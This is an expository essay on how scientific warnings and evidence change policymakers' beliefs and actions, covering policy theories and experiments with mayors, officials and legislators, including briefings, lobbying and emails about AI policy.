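# What changes policymakers' minds about the risks of new technologies

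## What counts as changing a policymaker's mind, and how could anyone tell?

Warnings about a new technology usually start with specialists, such as the scientists who study it or the engineers who build it. Policymakers (legislators, ministers, heads of government, senior officials and the staff who advise them) then decide how to respond. Since 1945 specialists have warned governments about nuclear and biological weapons, recombinant DNA (genetic material that biologists combine from different organisms), chemicals that damage the ozone layer and, more recently, artificial intelligence. Some of these warnings led to treaties that still bind governments, but many led to no action.

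A specialist with bad news can tell a policymaker plainly what she believes, including her doubts, or she can shape the message for its effect on him. People who do this work disagree, often sharply, about which works better. Comparing the two requires knowing what would count as success.

### Belief, position, decision, lasting policy

A scientist who says she changed a senator's mind could mean that the senator now privately believes something new, said something new in public, or voted differently, or that a policy now exists that will remain after the senator leaves office. These often don't happen together. A senator may become convinced that a pesticide is dangerous and still vote to allow it because farmers at home depend on it. Another may vote to ban it without reading anything about it, because the party leader asked.

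When most people talk about changing a policymaker's mind, they mean changing what the policymaker privately believes. The technical term is belief updating, which means a change in how likely or how serious someone thinks something is after receiving information. Nobody can observe this directly. The National Research Council's *Using Science as Evidence in Public Policy* (2012), a review of decades of scholarship on how governments use research, treats officials' thought processes as inaccessible and doubts that officials themselves can say precisely how they used what they read.

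Stated positions are easy to observe but hard to interpret. A minister who quotes a study may have learned from it, or may have looked for it after making up her mind. The political scientist William Gormley, whom the National Research Council quotes with approval, thinks officials more often use science to support an opinion they already hold than to form a new one. Votes and decisions are on the record, but they can change without anyone changing their mind, because voters can replace the people who make them.

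Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) counts adoption as successful once a government has selected an idea over its rivals and formally adopted it. That is a sensible place to stop when studying political agendas, but it is too early for a technology whose dangers may take decades to play out, because a new majority can repeal a law two years after the old one passed it. Durable policy change is a stricter standard: a law, rule or treaty that is still in force after ten years, that officials still apply, and that has survived at least one change of government. Surviving a change of government shows that the policy no longer depends on the people whom the specialists first persuaded. A threshold of five or twenty years would also be defensible. A durable policy can still be bad. Every AI law that dates from 2023 or later is too recent to judge by the ten-year standard.

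### How expert knowledge gets into government

In the 1960s the US government asked Carol Weiss, later a Harvard professor, to evaluate one of its anti-poverty programs. She delivered three volumes and heard nothing back. Much of her later work dealt with what governments do with research. Her best-known paper, *The Many Meanings of Research Utilization* (1979), describes the conditions needed for a study to directly determine a decision. According to AcaWiki's summary, an official must face a well-defined decision and have the authority to make it, and the decision must depend at least partly on information. The findings must be clear and strong, arrive while the question is still open, make sense to the official, and not conflict with strong political interests. Weiss thought this happened occasionally, mostly on small matters.

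Far more often, Weiss argued, ideas from research seep into general conversation over years, until officials see a problem differently without being able to name a study that changed their view. She called this enlightenment. Conaway, who has spent a career trying to bring research and policy closer together, stresses a related point from a 1977 article by Weiss, that officials turn to research less for solutions than to understand a problem. Weiss recognized that wrong and oversimplified ideas spread this way too, and she suggested the word "endarkenment" for the result. She was writing about social science, and a measurement of the atmosphere may well influence an official more strongly than a study of schools does. Still, if minds change gradually over a decade, a researcher who checks votes six months after a briefing will miss most of the change.

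John Kingdon, an American political scientist, focused more on timing. His 1984 book on the US federal government described three "streams" that mostly run separately: attention to problems, which shifts abruptly; solutions, which specialists revise for years until they are feasible and acceptable; and politics, or whether the people in charge have a motive to act. Major change needs all three at once, during what Kingdon called a window of opportunity. Most windows close before anyone exploits them, according to *Multiple streams analysis* (Cairney and Zahariadis, 2016). A focusing event, which is a sudden and visible incident such as an explosion, can open a window, though Kingdon thought it would hold attention only if it confirmed a worry policymakers already had.

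He also noticed that attention may last only when policymakers know a solution exists, so a frightening warning without a proposal may fade quickly. In many cases, the motive to act comes only with new people, after an election.

Kingdon's scheme fits almost anything, which is a weakness. Cairney and Zahariadis cite a count of 311 studies that applied it between 2000 and 2014, covering at least 65 countries, and ask whether scholars can make its metaphor precise enough to test. The scheme also began as an account of how issues reach the agenda. Zohlnhöfer and Herweg, in *Alive and Kicking at 40*, list its extension to later stages of policymaking among the advances of the past decade.

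The political scientist Peter Haas asked who supplies the knowledge. His *Introduction* (1992) to a journal's special issue defined an epistemic community as a network of recognized experts who share values, beliefs about cause and effect, standards for judging evidence, and a policy aim. Governments turn to such networks when they are uncertain, often after a shock, which sometimes comes from the experts' own findings.

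Haas's contributors drew on two rival views, that shaken leaders defer to whoever can give credible technical advice, and that they defer only to advice that serves ends they already had. Haas left room for both. He granted that leaders sometimes call in experts to endorse a decision or share the blame for it, but thought that even then the experts might steer the policy in a direction the leaders had not intended. Experts who win posts in ministries and international secretariats can also keep their influence after the crisis, which is one way a policy might last. The cases in his volume ranged from whaling to the ozone negotiations. Cross (2013), in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, complains that most research since then has been limited to groups of scientists and to single case studies.

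Haas wrote that members of an epistemic community would withdraw from the debate if evidence undermined their account of cause and effect, while an interest group would not. This is a good test of honesty, but it is hard to run because such evidence seldom appears.

### From candor to manufactured doubt

Candor means saying what one believes, including the uncertainty and the facts that count against it, and saying the same thing to every audience. Engineered persuasion means choosing a message's content, timing or staging for its effect on the listener. These are the ends of a scale, and a lot of real advocacy falls between them.

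Suppose a materials scientist tests a new home battery by charging 400 of them in a very hot room and another 400 at ordinary temperatures. If she is candid, she tells the minister something like this: "Three of the 400 caught fire in extreme heat, and none did in normal conditions. I think there's about a one-in-five chance that the design is at fault. Two colleagues think it was a bad batch. I would hold back sales in the hottest regions until we've repeated the test."

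She might instead say, "Three of these batteries burst into flames in our tests, in the kind of heat your region had last July. People mount them on the bedroom wall." All of that may be true, but it is strategic framing, which means choosing which true things to stress because they will move the listener. She no longer mentions the cool-room result or the colleagues. She would talk to the finance minister about insurance claims.

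Or she might say, "These batteries will burn down homes this summer. The science is settled." This is overstatement, which means claiming more danger, benefit or certainty than the speaker's evidence supports.

In the last version, other laboratories repeat the test over two years and find the design fault every time. The manufacturers' trade association then pays for a glossy report and a panel of friendly experts, and tells the minister, "Scientists still disagree about these batteries. It would be irresponsible to regulate before the research is complete." That would have been a fair comment in the week after the first test, before other laboratories had repeated it. Now it is manufactured doubt, a campaign to make settled findings look unsettled in order to delay rules.

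The line between candor and strategic framing is the hardest to draw, because nobody can say everything and most problems allow several accurate descriptions. Cairney and Zahariadis give the example of tobacco, which over five decades people have described as a source of jobs and tax revenue, as a harmful product that adults are free to use, and as part of a public health epidemic. A speaker can choose one of these descriptions and still be candid, depending on why she chose it and whether she would swap it for another when talking to a different policymaker. Since motives are private, the practical check is to compare what the same person told different audiences.

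Organization is separate from honesty. A campaign can hire staff, book forty meetings, and time them for the week a committee drafts its bill, and still send people who say exactly what they believe, including their doubts. A lone professor with no budget can exaggerate wildly. If the campaign wins, its victory may be evidence that good organization works, but little evidence about whether candor does.

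### Three kinds of evidence

In a field experiment, researchers randomly assign real policymakers to receive a contact, such as a briefing, or not, and compare what the two groups do afterward, as one team did with Brazilian mayors. Random assignment matters because officials who choose to attend a briefing about a risk are probably already worried about it. A good field experiment is the best available evidence that a contact caused a change in behavior.

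Randomized experiments on policymakers are also difficult to arrange. *Conducting quantitative studies with the participation of political elites* (Vis and Stolwijk, 2020) describes such work as typically challenging. Legislatures are also small, which makes real effects hard to detect. If researchers briefed half of a group of 200 legislators, and 30% of the group would have signed the bill anyway, chance alone could easily produce a gap of a dozen percentage points between the two halves. A briefing that won over ten extra legislators in a hundred might therefore go unnoticed. Legislators also talk to each other, so the unbriefed half may hear what was in the briefing. For presidents, researchers can't randomly assign who hears about a bomb.

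A survey experiment is a questionnaire in which researchers randomly vary the information respondents see and compare their answers. Its great advantage is control, since researchers can give the same warning with or without a sentence about its uncertainty. But respondents only state a position, usually within minutes and with nothing at stake.

Many researchers also question students or members of the public instead of politicians. It is unclear how much this matters. Marginal Revolution's *Are the elites worse than you think?* (2020), a blog post, quotes the political scientist Joshua Kertzer, who argues that his colleagues overstate how differently elites and the public make decisions. He attributes many of the differences in their political attitudes to the makeup of the two groups rather than to elites' expertise. This gives some support to using substitutes, but ordinary respondents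 don't have to please a party leader or face voters, so their answers are probably a better guide to what politicians believe than to how they vote.

Process tracing means using documents and interviews to reconstruct which step led to which in a single case. Bennett and Checkel's *Process tracing* illustrates this with fifty dominoes lying on a table. To find out whether the first one knocked down the rest or somebody bumped the table, an investigator would ask whether anyone heard them fall in succession and look at how they lie.

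Collier (2011), in *Understanding Process Tracing*, sorts clues by their strength, and his scheme carries over easily to persuasion. Imagine the claim that a physicist's briefing turned a president against a weapon:

- The president started using one of the physicist's phrases. This is a "straw in the wind", mildly encouraging and no more.
- The president decided after the briefing. This is a "hoop" that the claim has to jump through. Had the decision come first, the claim would be dead, but passing the test only keeps it alive.
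- The president wrote in a diary that night that the briefing was the reason. This is a "smoking gun". Its absence would prove little, as many presidents keep no diary.

Collier's strongest category, the "doubly decisive" clue, confirms one explanation and eliminates all the others. Single clues that do both are rare in social science, so investigators usually have to combine several weaker ones.

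Only process tracing can readily follow a policy through decades or examine a head of government's decision, so anyone studying durable change has to rely on it. But one case may not resemble the next. Bennett and Checkel concede that generalizing is a problem and warn that different paths can lead to the same outcome.

### Where the historical record misleads

People remember the warnings that worked. Weiss judged that most studies leave no discernible mark on policy, and few historians write about briefings that ministers quickly forgot. Studying only the remembered cases can therefore make a tactic look more effective than it was. Suppose that eight of ten celebrated successes involved some exaggeration, but so did 72 of 90 forgotten failures. The proportion is 80% in both groups, so the comparison gives no reason to think that exaggerating helped.

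Leaders also give flattering accounts of their own reasons. A president would rather be seen to have followed the science than the polls, and the scientist who gave the briefing has reason to agree. Bennett and Checkel advise researchers to ask what a source stood to gain, to weigh private remarks differently from public ones, and to remember that whoever controls an archive decides what it releases. They add that people are more convincing when they argue against their own interest, as Warren Buffett does when he calls for higher taxes on the wealthy. A costly signal, such as resigning and giving up money, is similarly convincing because a person would be unlikely to send it without believing the message.

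Researchers can check a person's account against evidence that the person could not have shaped. In a study of small groups inside international organizations, Checkel used interviews and documents to predict what classified minutes would show about how members took on the group's norms. When the minutes were later released, they matched his predictions.

The third trap, several causes acting at once, is probably the worst. A warning, an accident, an election and a cheap substitute for the dangerous product may all arrive within a year or two. Checkel traced how persuasive appeals might lead decision-makers to change their minds, but critics replied that the arguments could have succeeded because wider public debate had already made them respectable. He came to agree that he had neglected that possibility. It helps a little to compare countries where an expert community was active with countries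 where none was, as Haas's volume does, but such countries always differ in other ways too.

### Five questions for every case

Some of these problems have no cure. Putting the same questions to every case, failures included, at least makes the cases comparable.

1. Who spoke? This covers the speakers' standing, who paid for their work, and what they stood to gain or lose.
2. What did they believe? Letters, private notes and what they did with their own careers and money are better guides here than memoirs.
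3. What did they say, and did they say it to everyone? The distance between this answer and the one before it is the measure of candor.
4. What changed: a belief, a stated position, a decision, or only the people in office? And what else was happening at the time that might have changed it anyway?
5. How long did it last? For a measure less than ten years old, nobody knows yet.

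## Do officials change their beliefs when shown research?

To find out whether an official's belief has changed, researchers need to record it before and after the official sees the evidence. Several teams have done this over the past decade with mayors, school officials and state treasury staff. On average, the officials' beliefs moved toward the evidence, though usually only part of the way. There is much less evidence that the officials then acted differently.

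### The Brazilian mayors

*How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021) reports the most thorough work, two experiments covering 2,150 Brazilian municipalities. The researchers worked with a national confederation whose conferences attract thousands of local politicians. Brazilian mayors are a reasonable stand-in for more senior leaders because voters elect them directly and they have wide control over matters such as preschools and local taxes.

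In the first experiment, 764 officials, about half of them mayors, answered a questionnaire on a tablet during conference breaks in 2017 and 2018. They read about early childhood programs and estimated how much one would raise children's cognitive skills in their own municipality. They answered in standard deviations, the usual unit for comparing test results across studies. For scale, they read that an extra year of high school in Brazil is worth about 0.2. The average official guessed an optimistic 0.42 for the early childhood program.

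The researchers then used the tablet to offer each official the result of a real study, chosen at random from four. Officials bid for it with lottery tickets that could win them a trip to the United States. On average they offered 45 of their 100 tickets, which the researchers value very roughly at $36. Most officials received the result whatever they bid, so the findings aren't limited to those who wanted it most. Officials then gave a new estimate for their own municipality.

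The researchers describe the change with a simple formula:

new belief = (1 − π) × old belief + π × the study's result

Here π is the weight the official puts on the study. At 0 she ignores it, and at 1 she adopts its result. An official who only wants to be accurate should use a higher π when she was unsure to begin with or when the study is precise. The average π was about one-third. An official who had guessed 0.4 and then read about a study that found 0.1 would typically end up near 0.3.

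Individuals varied a lot. About 28% didn't change their beliefs, 15% moved away from the study's result, and 13% moved past it. Some of this variation is an artifact of the tablet, which accepted answers only in steps of 0.1, so small changes could disappear or look larger than they were.

Officials gave more weight to larger studies, but the difference was much smaller than statistics would justify. The Colombian study had about eleven times as many participants as the Jamaican one. Under some simplifying assumptions, officials should have given it about eleven times as much weight relative to their own guesses, but they gave it less than twice as much. Mayors from left-wing parties gave the studies more weight than other mayors did, though the researchers call such patterns suggestive at best. In an earlier version of the paper, the researchers also report telling some participants, truthfully,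 that recent left-wing governments had supported these programs. This had no clear effect on officials on the left or the right.

All this happened within minutes, and participants may have wanted to please the researchers. The second experiment is more informative because it followed what municipalities did. In late 2016, recently elected mayors gathered in Brasília for training before their terms began. The researchers selected 1,818 of them, from municipalities of 5,000 to 100,000 people, and randomly invited 881 to a 45-minute session on raising local tax revenue. A local instructor explained that reminder letters had gotten more people to pay their taxes in trials. She described the wording that worked, such as stating the deadline and mentioning that most people pay on time.

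Between 15 and 24 months later, callers who did not know which mayors had been invited phoned the municipalities and asked whether they sent reminders. About 32% of municipalities in the comparison group did. Attending the session raised the figure by 10 percentage points.

The 10 points is the estimated effect of attending the session. Only 38% of the invited mayors came, so the average effect across everyone invited was about four points. The standard error for attending is 5.3 points, so the true effect could be close to zero or as high as 20. Beliefs had also changed more than a year after the session. Mayors who attended gave estimates of what the letters achieve that were closer to the research, and so did their tax officials, which suggests that the mayors passed the information on.

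Hjort and colleagues concede that some mayors may simply have learned that reminder letters were an option, and that a recommendation without the evidence might have worked as well.

Reminder letters are also about as easy to sell as a policy can be. They are cheap and offend almost nobody. They bring in money for the mayor's own budget, and mayors had told the researchers beforehand that they wanted more revenue. After one tax deadline, a mayor can see whether payments rose. It probably also helped that the invitation came from an organization to which over 80% of municipalities belong. The source of the advice mattered for another uncontroversial policy, whose adoption rose by 65% when the institution recommending it shared the local policymaker's ideology (García-Hombrados, Jansen and colleagues, *Ideological Alignment and Evidence-Based Policy Adoption*). A minister who hears that a profitable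 product may be dangerous has to confront an industry, and may wait decades to learn whether it was worth it.

### Six weeks later

Nakajima (2021), in *Evidence-Based Decisions and Education Policymakers*, tested how long new beliefs last among 2,079 employees of state and local education agencies in the United States. Participants predicted how much charter schools, which are publicly funded but independently run, would raise math scores in an unnamed city. On average they expected almost no gain, about 0.03 standard deviations.

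Some of them then saw researchers' estimate of 0.25, while others saw the same estimate with a short explanation of how the researchers reached it. Charter schools with too many applicants hold lotteries for places, so researchers can compare the children who won with those who lost. Both groups put about 35% weight on the estimate, much like the Brazilian officials.

Six weeks later Nakajima sent a follow-up survey, designed to look unrelated. The weight had fallen to 7% among officials who had seen only the estimate, but was 20% among those who had also read the explanation. When Nakajima asked what had informed their views on charter schools, about 35% of the officials who had read the explanation mentioned research, compared with 18% of a control group that had seen no estimate.

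This result is a reason to discount every study that measures belief only once, minutes after showing the evidence, because much of the effect may be gone by the next month. It also gives some support to candor, since being candid includes explaining how one knows something. However, the experiment can't show whether admitting doubt helps or hurts, because both versions of the researchers' estimate included a range of uncertainty.

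Nakajima also invited the officials to recommend priorities to their own agencies, and said that the agencies would consider the answers. Even those who had read the explanation ranked charter schools no differently from anyone else. The test was rather blunt, because someone can learn that charter schools work well and still think that a teacher shortage is more urgent. But it is one of the few attempts to see whether a changed belief affects anything else, and it found no effect.

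### When the news is bad

In most of these experiments, researchers told officials that something works. Officials may respond differently to a warning that something doesn't work or might do harm.

In *Toward an Understanding of the Political Economy of Using Field Experiments*, Briscese and List (2024) describe working with the Illinois state treasurer to email 150,000 residents about college savings accounts. They offered some residents $10, $50 or $100 for opening one. Many states use incentives like these, but only 21 people opened an account.

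Before a national conference of state treasury staff, the researchers asked 143 attendees to guess the results of a smaller pilot, with a chance of a gift card for accuracy. The staff expected about 5% of the residents who were offered no money to open an account, but only one person in 1,875 had. The half of the staff who were then shown the pilot's results lowered their forecasts for the full trial. When given an imaginary $100,000 to spend, they also moved money from expanding the scheme to testing something else.

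So these officials accepted the bad result. Briscese and List conclude that it also put them off experiments in general, which is plausible, but the evidence is thin. Interest in attending a meeting about joint research averaged 60% among those who had seen the results and 67% among those who hadn't. At the end of the survey, 4% of the first group clicked on links to guides about running trials, compared with 11% of the second. The sample was so small that the gap in clicks comes to about five people, and neither difference is statistically significant by the usual standard. The same officials had also just said they would spend more on new trials.

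Another of its results may matter more for warnings. Staff whose offices often used such incentives seem to have changed their minds less in response to the bad news. They may have had good reasons from experience, or they may not have wanted to hear it.

Eva Vivalt and Aidan Coville found something similar on a larger scale when they gave results about development programs to 378 policymakers, recruited mostly at World Bank and Inter-American Development Bank events. According to Briscese and List, these policymakers changed their beliefs more when a program had done better than they expected. Hjort and colleagues looked for the same difference in Brazil and didn't find it.

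These two results seem to conflict, possibly because people who work in development have more invested in the success of development programs than a mayor has in a preschool study from Jamaica. If so, the officials who promote a technology will be the hardest to convince of its risks.

### Strong evidence, weak evidence and a good story

Good Authority's *Do policymakers listen to evidence or their own biases?* describes an experiment by Daniel Bergan and three colleagues with 232 elected local officials in the United States, including mayors and school board members. Each official read evidence on two of four policies, which included rent control and "stand-your-ground" self-defense laws. The evidence was either strong, from several large studies, or weak, such as a local news story about a single small program. Strong evidence raised support for a policy by about one point on a seven-point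 scale, while weak evidence hardly changed it.

*Can Politicians Discriminate Between Good and Bad Evidence?* reports three experiments with 3,500 mayors and councillors from six Western democracies. The politicians gave somewhat less weight to unreliable evidence, but most still treated it as informative. When the reported effect was large, poor evidence persuaded them as much as good evidence did.

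Both studies could be right, since a news story about one small program doesn't promise much. But the European result deserves more weight because its sample was fifteen times as large. It means that someone who claims a dramatic effect on thin evidence may persuade officials as well as someone who spent years on a careful study, at least until somebody checks the evidence.

In a survey of 1,509 civil servants in Pakistan, economists directly compared the effects of stories and data. They gave some officials an anecdote in favor of a government policy and others statistics from a representative survey or an experiment. Both raised support, but the statistics raised it more on average. However, one parent's account of how tracking teachers' attendance had improved a child's schooling raised support more than the statistics did. For four of the twelve policies, favorable statistics slightly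 reduced support, though this could be chance.

Many of these civil servants also had trouble reading data. The economists showed them a table of harvests for farmers who had used a new seed and farmers who hadn't, and asked which group was more likely to have done better. Their answers were no more accurate than guesses, and US adults often fail similar questions. This means a statistic can persuade an official who has misunderstood it. Training may help. VoxDev's *Training policymakers in econometrics* reports that teaching Pakistani deputy ministers to think about cause and effect increased their demand for causal evidence and their response to it.

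### Do politicians resist evidence they dislike?

Motivated reasoning means judging information by whether it supports what a person already wants to believe. If politicians reason this way, showing them research may only entrench their views.

*The Role of Evidence in Politics* (2019), by Martin Baekgaard and four colleagues, reports survey experiments in which Danish politicians interpreted information that either fit or contradicted their existing attitudes. Those attitudes biased their interpretations. The researchers expected more evidence to reduce the bias, but it made the bias worse.

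*Do Policy Makers Listen to Experts?* (Lee, 2021) reports a more hopeful result from a survey of 690 state and local policymakers in the United States. Those who read a sentence stating what university experts had concluded about one of three disputes moved toward the experts' view, whichever party it favored. The experts had concluded that needle exchanges do not increase drug use, which Democrats tend to welcome; that rent control does not increase the supply of affordable housing, which suits Republicans better; and that genetically modified food is safe to eat.

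Support for the policy shifted by only a quarter to half a step on a seven-point scale, and for needle exchanges the shift was too small to distinguish from zero. Estimates of how many experts held the view shifted more, which is unsurprising because Lee had just told people what experts had concluded. Hicks, Bondi and colleagues (2024), in *Reproducing Do Policymakers Listen to Experts?*, re-ran the analysis and got nearly identical results. This makes a coding error unlikely, but it doesn't test the finding on new data.

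Lee's appendix also contains a hint of partisan bias in how people responded to research. By a simple count of who ended up on the experts' side, the finding about rent control persuaded about 21% of Republicans but only 5% of Democrats. Lee acknowledges that the data can't rule out motivated reasoning.

The Danish and American studies conflict less than they seem to because they measured different things. Baekgaard's team tested whether politicians read evidence correctly when it clashed with their attitudes. Lee measured which way policymakers' views shifted on average after they heard a conclusion that was hard to misread. Members of the same town council could misread a table of figures in favor of their own side and still move somewhat toward the experts' view when they hear it.

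Officials can also learn from evidence and remain divided. *More Accurate, But No Less Polarized* (Lee, Nyhan and colleagues, 2021) compared the factual beliefs of US officials with those of the public. The officials were better informed, but the gap between the parties was just as wide. Suppose one official thinks a program raises incomes by 0%, another thinks 60%, and both read a study that says 30%. If each puts one-third weight on the study, they end up at 10% and 50%, closer but still far apart. Outside an experiment, they might never read the same study. Most of the Brazilian mayors invited to hear about tax letters didn't come.

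### Risks that have no track record

All of these experiments concerned an existing kind of program or product, and usually someone had already measured its effects. The scientist with three burned batteries out of 400 also has results to report, but a biologist worried about an organism that nobody has made yet can offer only a forecast and her reasons for it.

Some evidence suggests that officials respond to forecasts and expert judgment. Lee's policymakers saw only a sentence about what experts had concluded, without any data. One group of Nakajima's officials saw only a prediction by other education officials, and they still gave it about 25% weight at first. So the biologist's warning would probably have some effect on an official's beliefs, especially if she explains how she reached it.

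But Lee's officials heard one clear conclusion, whereas experts on a new danger often disagree. The Brazilian formula implies that an official should put less weight on any one expert when they disagree, and it would be unfair to call that resistance to evidence.

Policymakers also prefer local evidence, which isn't available for a new technology. In *Local Knowledge, Formal Evidence, and Policy Decisions* (Vivalt, Coville and KC, 2024), policymakers chose between hypothetical programs to raise school enrollment. They would accept an effect 5.4 percentage points smaller if a local expert recommended the program, and 6.4 points smaller if the evidence came from an impact evaluation in the same country. Without such an evaluation, a local expert's recommendation may count for even more.

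Findings about whether changed beliefs lead to action probably apply least well to dangerous technologies. Even for ordinary programs, the evidence that they do is limited. Adoption rose in the Brazilian trial and in the one by García-Hombrados and colleagues, but both promoted uncontroversial policies, and the charter school study found no change in what officials recommended. Decisions about dangerous technologies also usually involve many people, and groups don't necessarily use evidence better than individuals do. *Policy Decisions and Evidence Use among Civil Servants* (Metzger, Svoronos and Khan, 2020) found that small groups of Pakistani civil servants performed no better than their members had alone, partly because they failed to pool what each member knew.

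Officials need to know what a measure would cost and whether they could carry it out. The People Lab's *What policymakers want* (2026) notes that studies often report this information only in part or leave it out, and a warning about a future danger can easily have the same gap. Even if a biologist includes the information in her warning, she is asking for something harder than sending reminder letters. A mayor who sends letters can count the extra money they bring in and stop if there isn't any. A minister who restricts a dangerous experiment faces political opposition at once, and if the rule works, the harm never occurs, so her successor may not see why the rule was needed.

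## Do briefings and lobbying change what legislators do?

Much of what legislators do is on record. They vote, introduce bills, and cosponsor colleagues' bills by publicly adding their names in support, often long before any vote. Over the past two decades, political scientists have used these records to test whether emails, calls and visits change what legislators do. Some did, usually by a few percentage points and mostly among legislators who were already sympathetic. Several others had no detectable effect.

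### Emails about AI

In late 2021, a year before ChatGPT appeared, the political scientists Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 US state legislative offices. Their paper, *Narratives and expert information in agenda-setting* (2023), describes three kinds of message. Some offices got a story, some got expert information with a fact sheet, and a control group got only background on the think tank and a link to its website. Each kind came in two versions, one about technological competition and one about ethics. The competition story was about US rivalry with China, and the ethics story was about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition.

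The researchers counted an office as engaged if someone there clicked a link to read more, or registered for or attended a webinar that December. Engagement was 28% higher than in the control group among offices that received expert information, and 34% higher among those that received a story. The researchers treat the two as equally effective. The competition and ethics versions also did equally well.

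These are relative increases. If 10 in every 100 control offices had engaged, a 34% increase would mean between 13 and 14 in 100.

Clicks and webinar attendance measure attention. A staffer may click because she agrees, because she disagrees, or because facial recognition is new to her. The control offices were given only an organization's website to look at, so part of the gap may exist because the other emails offered something more interesting to click on. The trial also can't show whether any office later supported an AI bill. It compared true stories with facts, so it can't show how well either attracts attention compared with exaggeration.

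Schiff and Schiff found more engagement in states that had not yet passed AI laws, and much more in legislatures with plenty of staff and resources, so the legislators who most needed outside help were among the hardest to reach. Legislators who were merely curious about AI in 2021 may also have positions to defend by now. AI policy looked bipartisan in its early years, but Schiff (2025) asks in *How new issues become polarized* whether it will stay that way.

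Sending legislators many more emails can affect what they say in public. During the pandemic, Scott, Collier and colleagues sent up to 75 research summaries to each of 3,034 state legislators on health committees, and none to 1,016 others (*SciComm Optimizer for Policy Engagement*, 2023). The first group published 24% more social media posts about COVID-19 that contained research language. The team identified this language by searching for set phrases. That method can't show whether legislators understood the research or voted differently because of it.

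### Researchers on call for Congress

Some of the same researchers had already tried a more personal approach in the US Congress, called the Research-to-Policy Collaboration. A trained associate visited congressional offices and asked what the staff were working on in child and family policy and what they needed to know. The program then matched each office with researchers in that field, who could meet the staff, write briefs, comment on draft bills or testify, but were not allowed to lobby.

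*Lawmakers Use of Scientific Evidence Can Be Improved* (Crowley, Scott and colleagues) reports a randomized trial of the program with 96 offices in 2019. The comparison offices received only publicly available research materials. Over six months, about 23% more of the program offices than of the comparison offices introduced child and family bills containing research language. The program offices were no more likely to introduce child and family bills overall, which the program did not try to change.

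So the program seems to have changed how offices wrote their bills. It is hard to say how much the bills improved, because a bill that only called for a study could count as using research. The staff who took part also placed 7% more value on research as a way to understand an issue, which is close to what Weiss meant by enlightenment. They placed no more value on it for developing a particular policy.

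Writing in Issues in Science and Technology in 2023, Crowley and Scott note in *To Support Evidence-Based Policymaking, Bring Researchers and Policymakers Together* that federal behavioral health bills that cited scientific evidence were over three times as likely to become law as those that didn't. This is only a correlation. Legislators probably put more work, including finding research to cite, into bills they expect to pass.

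### The intern, the advocate and the lobbyists

As a graduate student, Adam Zelizer persuaded the Veterans Caucus of a southern state legislature to take him on as an unpaid intern. The caucus was a bipartisan group of members interested in veterans' affairs. In 2015 he briefed 76 legislators individually, each on four bills he had picked at random from a list of 16. He brought a one-page summary of what each bill would change and cost, and he made clear that the caucus had not endorsed any of the bills.

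In *Legislating while Learning*, Zelizer (2018) reports that legislators cosponsored 13.5% of the bills he had briefed them on and 8.1% of the others. That is about one extra cosponsor for every 20 times he briefed a legislator on a bill.

One of the bills had a drafting error serious enough to turn powerful interest groups against it, and Zelizer's briefings covered the error. The sponsor corrected it before the vote, but about 76% of the briefed legislators voted for the bill, compared with 93% of the rest. This is a single bill that Zelizer singled out afterward, so it can't prove much. But it suggests that legislators responded to what he told them, not just to the attention, and that bad news about a proposal can reduce support even after the problem is fixed.

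In *The Limits of Lobbying*, Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer (2023) tested whether it matters who briefs legislators. In 2016, again in a southern state, a caucus staffer and a citizen advocate presented the same information about veterans' bills to different legislators. The advocate was a disabled veteran and former legislative intern who interviewed legislators on his own public-access television show. He was well connected, and 22 of the 24 legislators on his list met with him.

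Legislators cosponsored 26.7% of the bills on the staffer's list for them, 13.5% of those on the advocate's list, and 16.3% of those in the comparison group. The staffer's lead was partly due to two popular bills that had by chance ended up on his lists unusually often. After the researchers adjusted for this, his effect shrank to 4 percentage points, with a standard error of 3.1, and the advocate's was slightly negative. Neither effect was distinguishable from zero.

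Camp and colleagues suggest that nonpartisan staff may be more credible than outside advocates. That fits Zelizer's result from 2015, when he was the insider with no stake in the bills. But the trial had one staffer and one advocate, who may have differed in charm as well as role.

In three further trials, professional lobbyists for colleges sent information about education funding to roughly 200 legislators in a northeastern state and asked them to tweet their support. Hardly anyone tweeted, whether or not they had received the information, and in the last trial nobody did. Tweets may have been the wrong measure. One legislator wrote back, "I am on board and talking to our Higher Ed Chair," which a lobbyist would probably value more than a tweet.

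The setting may matter as well. Camp and colleagues describe an experiment by Christian Grose and others in which lobbying a legislator's staff changed the legislator's public position when the lobbyist took the staffer out to dinner, but not when the lobbying took place in the capitol building. If this holds up elsewhere, it would support the idea that staging matters, since dinner adds no evidence.

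### Constituents and donors

Legislators seem to respond more to voters than to interns or lobbyists. In a trial that Daniel Bergan published in 2009, advocacy groups in New Hampshire asked supporters to email their own legislators about a bill for smoke-free workplaces, but only if those legislators had been randomly selected. The selected legislators were substantially more likely than the others to vote for the bill. Camp and colleagues also cite a trial by Yan, which found some evidence that calls from constituents affected state legislators but no effect from calls by an interest group's staff.

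An email from a constituent may contain no technical information, but it shows a legislator that a voter in her district cares about the bill. That can be reason enough for her to support it, even if her view of secondhand smoke stays the same. Bergan's result is therefore good evidence about how such emails affect legislators' decisions, but weak evidence about whether they change legislators' beliefs.

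Campaign donors get in to see more senior people. In 2013 the liberal group CREDO Action asked 191 congressional offices for meetings about a bill to ban a chemical. All the people who wanted to attend had given money to political campaigns, but the group revealed this to only 64 of the offices, chosen at random. The emails to the other 127 called them constituents. Kalla and Broockman, in *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (2016), report how high up the visitors got:

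| Most senior person who met them | "Constituents" | "Donors" |
|---|---|---|
| Member of Congress | 2.4% | 7.8% |
| Member or chief of staff | 2.4% | 12.5% |
| Any senior official | 5.5% | 18.8% |
| Anyone at all | 43.3% | 48.4% |

Changing a few words in an email made a meeting with the member or chief of staff about five times as likely, although the emails never claimed that the visitors had donated to that member. The percentages are based on small numbers, since only three offices in one group and eight in the other granted such a meeting.

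The access had no visible effect on the bill. Nine legislators cosponsored it during the trial, with the same share in each group, and Congress never voted on it. Kalla and Broockman caution against drawing strong conclusions from this, because so few legislators cosponsored the bill that the trial could not have detected a moderate effect. Several of the cosponsors' offices had never answered the emails.

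### Why some contacts worked and others didn't

Legislators have far more bills to consider than they can read, so they rely on people they have reason to trust, often colleagues. In the legislature where Zelizer worked, members shared office suites, usually with political friends. In *When one state legislator changes their position expect others to follow*, Zelizer (2019) estimates that for every ten legislators whom a research report persuaded to support a bill, eight officemates followed. He put the figure at about six in an interview with Grossmann (2022), *Policymakers Follow Informed Expertise*. Both figures are large. The officemates tended to follow weeks later, apparently after seeing what their colleague had done.

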